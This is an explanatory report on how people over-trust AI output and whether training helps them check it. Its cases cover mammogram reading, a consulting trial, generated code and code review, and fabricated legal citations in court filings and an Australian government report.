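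The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Knowing more about mammograms probably gave the experienced radiologists better grounds for disagreeing, though they may also have been less deferential. The experiment didn't include a comparison with human advice, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the AI label.

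A chatbot's error may do more harm across a hospital than a colleague's error, even if the two do equal harm to a single decision. A mistaken colleague usually advises a few people, who may know what that colleague tends to get wrong. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to every physician who asks the same question. A second opinion then offers little protection if it comes from a physician who accepted the same answer.

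Whether a course should teach physicians general scepticism depends on how much good advice helps them. Let B be the gain from correct advice and H the loss from wrong advice, each compared with having no advice. Ignoring all advice gives better average scores than using it when the share of wrong advice is greater than

B ÷ (B + H)

The second Lahore trial gives a rough estimate of 28 points for B + H. If B is 27.5, physicians should use the advice unless about 98% of it is wrong, but if B is 2, they should ignore it once more than 7% is wrong. Both values of B come from other trials, which makes these thresholds less reliable, and the calculation treats every lost mark as equally serious.

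Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is, may be a better aim than scepticism, but the term can refer to two different skills. One is knowing how often the model is right, which helps a physician decide whether to use it at all. The other is discrimination, the ability to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A physician who knows only that a model is right 90% of the time, and so accepts a random 90% of its answers, will correctly accept or reject an answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Accepting every answer would be correct 90% of the time, and doing better than that requires discrimination.

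### A short overview for consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised training at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. The trial involved 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those in comparable roles. The consultants first completed a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it. The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and later in a journal.

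The overview consisted of videos and documents that explained and illustrated effective ways to use GPT-4. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, says that the overview covered the technology's limitations as well as prompting.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as listing ideas and writing a press release. The other half advised an invented company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would answer incorrectly if someone just pasted in the material.

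| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly reduced the share of correct recommendations, by 19 percentage points across the two groups that had it. Without AI, 84.5% of participants were right, so the relative fall was about 23%, which is the figure reported by the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm.

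The evidence that the overview reduced accuracy is weaker. Consultants who received it were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those with GPT-4 alone, or about 13 fewer correct answers among 125 people. The difference was significant only at the 10% level in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' analyses (p between 0.08 and 0.10). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published rates runs from about 1 point better with the overview to 22 points worse. The trial provides no evidence that the overview helped on this case, and there is a good chance that it did harm.

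Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the losses among GPT-4 users in general to overreliance, but offer no separate explanation for the overview group. According to the BCG article, the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but the result doesn't mean all training is ineffective.

The times are consistent with overconfidence. Consultants with the overview finished the brand case almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. But they may instead have learned to use the tool more efficiently and handed over more of the work without feeling surer of the result. The shoe tasks also fit that explanation, because the overview led consultants to paste in more of GPT-4's text, and pasting correlated with better scores. Relying more on GPT-4 would improve results on tasks it does well and worsen them on a case it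 gets wrong.

In signal detection terms, the overview may have done the opposite of course A in the earlier worked example, by making people readier to accept output without improving their discrimination. The trial can't confirm this because each consultant did only one set of tasks, and everyone on the brand case had a problem chosen so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

Graders who didn't know the correct answer also scored each recommendation for coherence, based on how clear and persuasive it was. GPT-4 users scored higher than consultants without AI, even when their recommendations were wrong. A manager who reviews only the final memo might therefore be more impressed by a wrong recommendation if it was written with GPT-4.

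The consultants had more reason to be careful than participants in most laboratory experiments. Those who made an honest effort received recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, except for the bottom 5% of performers. The researchers also told supervisors who the top 20% were. These incentives didn't prevent overreliance, but the trial didn't vary them, so it can't show whether they reduced it.

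Current models might solve this brand case easily, and one case is limited evidence about training. The overview also mainly taught people to use GPT-4 more effectively, so its poor result may not apply to a course in checking. The consultants could have usefully checked GPT-4's recommendation against the interview notes they already had. Most of those working without AI reached the right answer from the material they had.

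## Training programmers to check generated code

Programmers can often check a model's work faster than the consultants could check a memo, because they can run the code. If it crashes or returns a wrong result, they find out in seconds. They can also write tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They can repeat these tests after every change.

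A test covers only the inputs someone thought of. Code can pass every test and still have a security hole, do something the customer didn't want, or have a design that makes later changes difficult. To find those faults, a programmer needs knowledge and often has to read the code slowly.

### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that finds a customer's orders in an online shop's database. The model returns this:

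```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The developer has two tests. One looks up Lee, who has two orders, and the other looks up Novak, who has none. Both pass.

The function is still unsafe, because it pastes the name straight into a database command. A quotation mark inside the name ends the name early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. Someone who enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name gets every customer's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the command.

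| Check | Effort | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Run the two tests | Seconds | Nothing |
| Add a test for a customer called O'Brien | About a minute | A crash, which leads to the injection flaw |
| Look for user input pasted into commands | A minute or two | The injection flaw itself |
| Ask the shop who may see which orders | A conversation | A missing permission check |
| Ask whether two customers can share a name | A conversation, then perhaps days of changes | A poor design |

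The O'Brien test takes as little effort as the other two, but only someone who knows that apostrophes cause trouble is likely to write it. Training could therefore help a lot by teaching a short list of awkward inputs to try and patterns to look for. In the earlier inequality, this would raise the chance that a check finds the fault while adding very little effort.

The last two faults would remain after the developer fixed the injection. If customers should see only their own orders, no test of the function as written will reveal that it lets anyone look up anyone's orders. Asking the model to write more tests may not help, because a model that misinterpreted the request can repeat the same error in the tests.

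In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks, some with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Codex is long obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models write insecure code, but it is an early example of people being more confident in worse code.

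### AI literacy and bad coding advice

In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025, published in a journal in 2026) used an online programming experiment to examine whether people who know more about AI are better at rejecting bad code. They measured AI literacy with a questionnaire and did not teach it, so the experiment can show how literate programmers behave, but not whether a course would make other programmers behave the same way.

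The protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, set out three short Python tasks for Americans who said they could program. For each task, participants wrote their own code, saw code from the assistant GitHub Copilot, and could then revise theirs. Afterwards they learned what share of the hidden tests each version had passed. Everyone received good code in the first and third tasks. In the second, one group received code with invented variables, such as columns that did not exist in the data file. Participants earned a bonus for each answer that passed all the tests. The journal BISE accepted the plan in January 2025, before data collection, according to its *Registered Reports* page. Accepting a plan before data collection makes it harder to choose hypotheses to fit the results.

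The main outcome was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = distance from first code to final code ÷ distance from first code to Copilot's code

A weight of 0 means that the participant changed nothing, and 1 means that they changed their code as much as they would have by copying Copilot's. The protocol averages three measures of distance, one of which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. If Copilot's code is 40 edits away from a participant's first attempt and the final version is 10 edits away from that attempt, the weight on that measure is 0.25.

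Leffrang and colleagues found that AI-literate programmers took less advice, especially but not only when it was bad. They describe this mistrust as both beneficial and detrimental. In the protocol, they had predicted instead that literate programmers would resist the bad code but accept good code on the next task more readily than others.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the published article, reports that among 542 programmers, bad advice lowered the weight of advice by 5.6% on the task where it appeared and by 9.4% on the next task, where the code was good again. Each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with a 3.5% lower weight. It is unclear from the summary whether these percentages are relative changes or points on the scale. If these second-hand figures are roughly right, the bad code reduced reliance on the next piece of good code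 more than on the bad code itself. That makes sense, because the programmers saw the test results only after submitting their final version.

The literacy effect also looks small. A programmer one standard deviation above average is more literate than about 84% of the others, and few short courses could raise an average programmer to that level. *Imperfections of Machine Learning* (Leffrang, 2025), a dissertation that includes this experiment, adds that literacy can be linked to aversion to algorithms in "non-linear ways", so a single average effect may not hold for both beginners and experts.

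The weight of advice is also an awkward measure for code. In the protocol's example of bad advice, Copilot lists eight columns, three of which do not appear in the good version. A careful programmer could respond correctly by copying the code and deleting those three, but this would count as taking most of the advice. A programmer who ignored Copilot and rewrote their own code from scratch could also score highly. Counting how many people left the invented columns in their final code would measure overreliance more directly.

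The study suggests that a course might teach programmers why such errors happen. Copilot invented the columns because it could not see the data file and had to guess its contents. Leffrang and colleagues argue that people tend to blame such errors on the model's general ability and overlook the missing context. A programmer who understands the cause knows to check any column, file or function name that the model was never shown. Like Chiang and Yin's short warning, this lesson shows users when to doubt the output.

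Teaching people about AI can increase their reliance on it. The protocol cites an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read instructions about AI delegated to it 14.1 percentage points more often. That AI improved performance on average, so delegating more was probably sensible. In the programming experiment, though, higher measured literacy went with less reliance, which is a good reason not to treat teaching and measured literacy as interchangeable.

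### Practice on planted bugs

Students who receive generated code often build on it instead of on their own work. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) found that after students generated code with a chatbot, their next submission was closer to that code than to their own previous attempt in 62% of cases.

 

Copying generated code isn't always a mistake, because the code may be right. Current models solve most beginners' exercises correctly, which is a problem for teachers because students seldom have a reason to read the code.

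In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) deliberately added bugs to generated code. They studied 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. As part of a graded assignment, students wrote a prompt for each task, and GPT-4o-mini generated the code. Whenever the code passed the hidden tests, the software prompted the same model for five versions with a realistic bug and showed the student the first that ran but failed the tests. In one case, code for sorting part of a list kept restarting its inner loop at the beginning instead of moving on. If the original code was already faulty, students saw it unchanged.

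Students could change the prompt or edit the code directly. When the bug was planted, they edited the code more often, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When their own prompt had caused the failure, they more often rewrote the prompt, for example by clarifying a constraint. In written reflections, students said they had gained useful practice in reading and debugging code and had become more careful about checking.

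The software partly explains the difference. A student who responded to a planted bug by writing a new prompt would normally get another planted bug, so editing the code was almost the only way to finish. The planted bugs were also small changes to working solutions, which should make them easier to fix than code based on a misunderstanding.

More importantly for overreliance, the students didn't have to discover that the code was wrong. The course had warned them to expect mistakes, and failed tests showed them when there was one. They practised the useful skill of repairing code, but never had to decide whether to accept code that seemed to work. Every student also did the same exercise, so the study compares responses to two kinds of bug and has no untrained comparison group.

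The exercise would give students practice at detecting bugs if the software included some correct code and hid the test results until students accepted or rejected each piece. Teachers could then count both missed bugs and rejections of correct code. Planting bugs also means a course doesn't have to wait for the model to fail, which was a problem for the Mayo Clinic instructors when their medical chatbot improved.

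Other classroom evidence is more limited. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025), a study of an introductory course that used Copilot, some students said Copilot's code was too complex for them to understand. They could still have run tests on it, so beginners may be ready to learn testing before they can learn much from reviewing generated code. UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Their Trust* describes a study lasting a few weeks in which most students' trust in such tools rose at first. Later, the students said they had realised they needed to be able to program without the tools.

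Programmers may ask more questions when they work with another person than when they work with an AI assistant. Saarland University (2025) describes an experiment with 19 students, six pairs working together and seven students working with Copilot. According to The Decoder's *Programmers using AI ask fewer questions and may learn less deeply*, the human pairs asked more questions, while many of the students using Copilot accepted its code because they assumed it was correct. The experiment is too small to be strong evidence, and adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's flight simulations.

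No randomised trial appears to have tested whether training makes professional developers better at checking generated code. Such a trial should include faults that ordinary tests miss, since a course could otherwise look successful merely by reminding people to run the tests.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Even without a trial, workplace records can show how much checking developers do. At most software companies, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines these records at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024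 to April 2026.

By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that adopting AI and continuing to use it had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

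| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell. The number that no human reviewed grew fastest. An approval without a comment may be careless, or the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say. Close reading is less likely to explain all of these approvals, though, because the number per reviewer doubled.

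Suppose a reviewer spends five hours a week on review, and their share of the company's pull requests rises from 20 to 40 a week. At the old rate of human review, they would read about 18 of the 20, with 17 minutes for each. At the new rate, they would read about 27 of the 40, with 11 minutes for each. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so if the reviewed ones were typical, the time available per line fell from about 29 seconds to 11.

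Teaching this reviewer a careful 20-minute inspection would have little effect, because the reviewer no longer has 20 minutes. The O'Brien test would still fit in the time available, as would a habit of reading the code that handles payments and permissions first. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Those decisions belong to managers, and training reviewers can't replace them.

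It is also unclear whether reviewers were too trusting of AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review. After the mandate, the AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than the others. If volume was the main problem, a warning about AI-written code would not have solved it. By the end, however, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, so reviewers may have come to treat all code alike.

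*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those without detected AI use. The study covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share of pull requests without detected AI use that received a human review stayed at about 80% throughout the period. The share for those with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors accounted for much of it.

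Records from other projects vary widely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many open-source projects may have nobody except the author available to review a change. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from humans. Comment counts can mislead if they include automated comments, which made up about half of the total at the company He and colleagues studied before the researchers excluded them.

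### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, though it might have risen if thinner review had let more faulty code through. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

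The merge rate says little about the quality of review, because an approval means less if reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, but a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. As a simple model,

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that someone notices and reverts

Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, and developers notice and revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 2%, and another 2% of changes stay in the product with a fault. If the share of faulty changes rises to 6% but developers notice and revert only a third of them because fewer people know the code, the revert rate is still 2%, but 4% of changes now stay in the product with a fault. With 3.1 times as many changes, about six times as many faulty ones stay in the product.

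These numbers are invented, and nothing in the company's records shows that this happened. The example shows only that the revert rate can stay flat while review gets much worse. The shop's order function could be used for years before anyone tried the malicious name, and a poor design usually leads to slow, expensive changes later rather than a prompt revert. Developers may also patch a fault instead of reverting the change, although the follow-up fixes that He and colleagues counted would include some of these patches.

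The flat revert rate is still useful evidence. If human reviewers had been catching many obvious faults and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have risen once about a third of pull requests had no human review. Perhaps the automated reviewers and tests caught those faults, or the human reviewers had never caught many of them. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that the records are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain.

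A company could measure review more directly by planting harmless defects in some pull requests, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and then, before release, removing any that reviewers missed. If it also assigned some reviewers to a course at random, it could test whether the training helped by comparing how many planted defects each group found under its normal workload.

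## Fabricated citations: court cases and teaching people to check sources

Courts around the world have recorded more than 2,000 cases of invented or misdescribed material, and hundreds of them involved lawyers. Lawyers should be the users most likely to catch a model's inventions, because they have a professional duty to check what they file and judges can punish those who don't. Looking up a legal citation is also even quicker than writing a test for a piece of code. The citation gives a case name, court, year and volume or database number, and a lawyer can type that number into a legal database in under a minute.

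### Three checks on one citation

A citation can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not contain the claim attributed to it, or it may contain the claim but not support the writer's conclusion. Some of these faults take much more effort to check for than others.

A citation in one lawsuit shows the difference. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing Jefferson Dunn, who used to run the state's prisons. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama for permission to question Johnson under oath. Their motion cited *United States v. Baker*, a 2013 appeal decision, as "confirming broad discovery rights". Discovery is the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. ChatGPT had supplied the citation. The court's order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) describes what a search for it finds.

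The first check is whether the source exists. The right court did issue a decision called *United States v. Baker* in 2013, but the motion gave volume and page numbers that were each wrong by a single digit. A different case appears at the cited page. A lawyer who searched only for the name might have assumed the mismatch was a typo and stopped checking.

The second check is whether the source supports the claim it was cited for in the motion. The real *Baker* is a criminal's appeal against a harsher sentence, so anyone who opened it would have seen that it did not.

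The third check would matter even if *Baker* had said exactly what the motion claimed. Both sides already agreed that Dunn's lawyers could question Johnson, who only wanted certain documents first, so a decision about broad discovery rights would not settle when that should happen. To see that, a lawyer has to understand the dispute and compare it with the one in the earlier case. The lawyer must also find out whether the earlier decision binds this judge and whether a later court has overruled it.

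The times in the table are invented, but they show how quickly the cost grows.

| Check | What it takes | Time per citation | Time for 60 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Looking up the name and number | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Does it say what the writer claims? | Finding and reading the passage | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| Does it support the conclusion? | Comparing the facts and reading later decisions | 30 minutes | 30 hours |

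An office assistant can do the first check, but the third needs a lawyer.

### From one New York case to 2,203

Fabricated citations became widely known through Judge Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury suit against an airline. The lawyers cited six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up, then stood by them when challenged, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he hadn't understood that it could invent cases, according to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*. If that was true, a simple warning might have kept the fake cases out of the filing.

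Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected such decisions since April 2023 in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Readers can send him cases. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that the database held 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

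Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database earlier that month and counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

A running total of cases can only rise, so it doesn't show whether new cases are becoming less frequent. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, but the fall may also reflect delays in adding recent decisions to databases. Better models are a less certain explanation, because *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson,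 2026) found no consistent fall in invented legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

### Firms that had already warned their lawyers

In June 2023, almost two years before the motion, the general counsel of Butler Snow, the firm that represented Dunn, emailed all its lawyers to warn that a language model's output could look perfectly researched and still be wholly inaccurate. Anyone using such a tool for research needed written permission and had to check the results fully by traditional methods. Some of the firm's lawyers had published articles on the dangers.

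Matthew Reeves, a partner, knew the policy. He asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of procedure and added the cases to two draft motions without looking any of them up. He told the court that this was "a serious error in judgment".

Two of Reeves's colleagues could have caught the five bad citations. William Cranford, who drafted and signed the motions, read Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors. He said he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, the head of the group, never read one motion and briefly scanned the other, because Reeves had already reviewed it. He said the group expected whoever added a citation to verify it. Neither man knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

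The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She took no action against the firm, which she found had acted reasonably.

The firm noted that the legal points in the motions were correct, since the lawyers later found real cases to support them. The judge called this "pure luck" and gave no credit for it. But the firm's argument suggests one reason a capable lawyer might skip the look-up, which is that someone who is sure of the law may see the citation as a formality and expect little harm from a wrong one.

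In a similar Illinois case from December 2025, a judge ordered a firm of about 440 lawyers to pay $50,000 and one of its partners to pay $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously", and the partner had published on the dangers of using AI without verification. She told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but not that it could make up a case. She also knew that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer said that he didn't consider checking cases part of his final review.

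Another firm had both a policy and its own research tool. In *Withers v. Aberdeen* (June 2026), a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers, on both sides, over invented citations. Mondaq's *All Lawyers In Action Removed From The Record For Misuse Of AI* reports that one of them, a Texan, said her firm had built the tool for legal research but not for Mississippi law. That limitation may explain why the tool failed, but it was also a good reason to check the tool's output.

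These explanations come from people trying to limit their punishment, so they may not be the whole truth. One New York lawyer told the court that she manually compares every citation with the original source. The judge found that she obviously had not done so in this case, because checking would have exposed the fakes at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints the decision.

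Still, in both the Alabama and Illinois accounts, several people handled each document, and each thought that checking the citations was someone else's job. Individual training might not fix that. Adding a second crew member also made no difference in Skitka's flight simulations. A firm may get more from naming one person who must look up every citation than from reminding everyone to be careful. Butler Snow promised more training and a review before each filing to confirm the "existence, accuracy, and relevance" of every citation, which correspond to the three checks above.

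Relying on another AI tool for the review can also fail. The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Looking up ten at random would have given him about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. He filed more false citations after the court questioned the first ones, and in February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client.

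### A consulting report in Australia

Invented references also appear in documents that no opposing lawyer will read. In 2025, Deloitte Australia reviewed the system behind the country's welfare compliance rules for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Its report, dated 4 July, contained more than a dozen fake references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court ruling, according to Business Now's *Deloitte Caught Using Hallucinating AI in Report for Australian Government*. Chris Rudge, an academic, found the errors by comparing the citations with their supposed sources.

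A welfare academic's concerns about errors in the report reached the department through a media enquiry. One listed reference included an author, a publisher, a year and exact page numbers. Such detail usually suggests that the writer consulted the book, but a language model can produce it just as easily for a book that doesn't exist.

The department replaced the report on 26 September. Its notice on the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee for the $290,000 report, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune, and later apologised to the department.

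In a lawsuit, the other side gains by finding a false citation. A government department that has paid for a report has less reason to check the footnotes, so invented references probably go unnoticed longer in these reports.

### What the cases cannot show

The cases prove that some people skip a one-minute check even when their profession requires it, their employer has warned them and a mistake could damage their careers. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody records the lawyer who looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then in Charlotin's database could be seen as a tiny share of American litigation, though nobody knows how many others went undetected.

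For the same reason, the cases can't show that warnings and training fail. Suppose a course prevents nine out of ten invented citations at a large firm. The database would include the tenth, along with the fact that the firm had trained its lawyers, but not the nine that were prevented.

*Johnson v. Dunn* is a rare case in which the lawyers' other filings were also checked. Butler Snow paid an outside firm to review more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from roughly the previous two years. The reviewers found no other invented cases and no real cases cited for unrelated points. Bad citations were thus rare in this group's work, even though its members didn't check one another's additions. But most of the citations probably didn't come from a chatbot, so the audit can't show how often the lawyers used AI output without checking it.

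Scientific publishing allows a better estimate, because researchers can examine every paper, including those by careful authors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026) describes a Columbia University study of PubMed, a database of medical and life-science research. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained fabricated references, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The tenfold rise is worrying, though the share of individual references that are fake must be much lower than one in 277, since a paper usually cites dozens of sources. The study doesn't show whether authors who had learned to check references had fewer fabricated ones.

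### Teaching people to check references

Judges have begun to order training as part of the penalty. Charlotin's database includes a Florida case in which two lawyers had to take a course on AI ethics and send proof of completion within about a month. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Proof of completion does not show whether a lawyer now looks up citations.

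Before that order, the Louisiana lawyer had received the sort of feedback that training tries to provide, when a law clerk found invented quotations in his first draft. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. A second lawyer in *Withers* filed invented citations in another court even after the first court had put her on notice. These examples are weak evidence of how most people respond to being caught, because those who change their habits don't appear in the records again.

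*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often than those who hadn't. Seeing fabricated citations may make people more careful, in which case teachers could show students examples in class, but students who check more will also find more fabrications. The survey also relies on students' reports of their own checking, which are unreliable evidence, as the New York lawyer's statement shows.

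The courses described earlier don't fill the gap, because nobody measured whether they led people to open outside sources.

A good trial could randomly assign law students to learn all three checks, only the look-up, or none of them. The researchers would then give the students a memo in which some citations are invented, some misdescribe a real case, and some describe a case correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Software could record which sources each student opened. The researchers would also need to count how many sound citations students rejected, and to repeat the test weeks later in an ordinary assignment without telling students it was a test.

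### Does the cheap check crowd out the others?

The look-up-only group would matter because teaching people only to look up citations could make them less likely to do the other two checks. A lawyer who has spent an hour confirming that 60 cases exist may feel that the citations are verified. Finding *Baker* in a database would have felt like confirmation, although the case had nothing to do with discovery.

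Confirming that every cited case exists would still miss many errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. The last two groups, nearly half the total, would pass that check. Their true share is probably higher, since a judge or opponent can spot a missing case more easily than a subtle misreading. Demir counted 933 cases, out of the 2,203 in Charlotin's database, that involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

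Demir's own experiment suggests how such errors arise. He gave models passages from American court opinions and asked them to pick the statement that matched what a cited case decided. In 1,670 items he removed the correct statement, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models, mostly cheaper ones, still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those items. Similarly, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a case to support a weak point may get a real case that doesn't support it.

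Software could help more with checking that a source exists than with checking that it says what it is cited for. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote LexisNexis's claim that its research tool delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A working link proves that a case exists, but the commercial tools these researchers tested still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to Demir. *Who Checks the Citations?* found that misrepresented content was the hardest kind of error for automatic checkers to detect.

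The way lawyers and judges respond to errors may have the same effect. In the Illinois case, the lead lawyer protested that only one of 58 citations was fake, but the other side then found 14 that did not support the points they were cited for. The judge who caught the New York lawyer's false account counted only wholly invented citations when he sanctioned her, and left out real cases that she had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading". If lawyers expect punishment mainly for invented cases, they have most reason to check for those. But their duty goes beyond checking that a case exists. The *Flycatcher* judge held that the lawyer would have broken the rules merely by citing cases he hadn't read.

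None of this proves that looking up a citation makes people read less. It could just as well encourage reading, since a lawyer who finds a case in a database already has the text on the screen. A course could teach students not to count a citation as checked until they have found the passage that supports the claim. How often people open sources and whether showing sources in the product helps are separate questions.

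The third check is too slow to apply to every citation, so students also need to learn which ones to choose. A brief may cite 60 cases but depend on five. At 30 minutes each, checking all 60 would take 30 hours, while checking those five takes two and a half. A Mississippi case in Charlotin's database suggests also checking citations that fit the argument unusually well. The judge in that case became suspicious because the invented cases fitted the argument so much better than the plaintiff's other citations.

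## Surveys and usage records: who says they check and who does

The New York lawyer who told a judge she compared every citation with its source was trying to avoid a penalty. People who answer a researcher's questionnaire have less reason to lie, but they may still remember checking more often than they did. Logs and browsing records don't depend on memory, but they miss checks people make in another window or on paper.

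### What office workers report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked each person for three real examples of using AI at work and whether they had thought critically while doing it.

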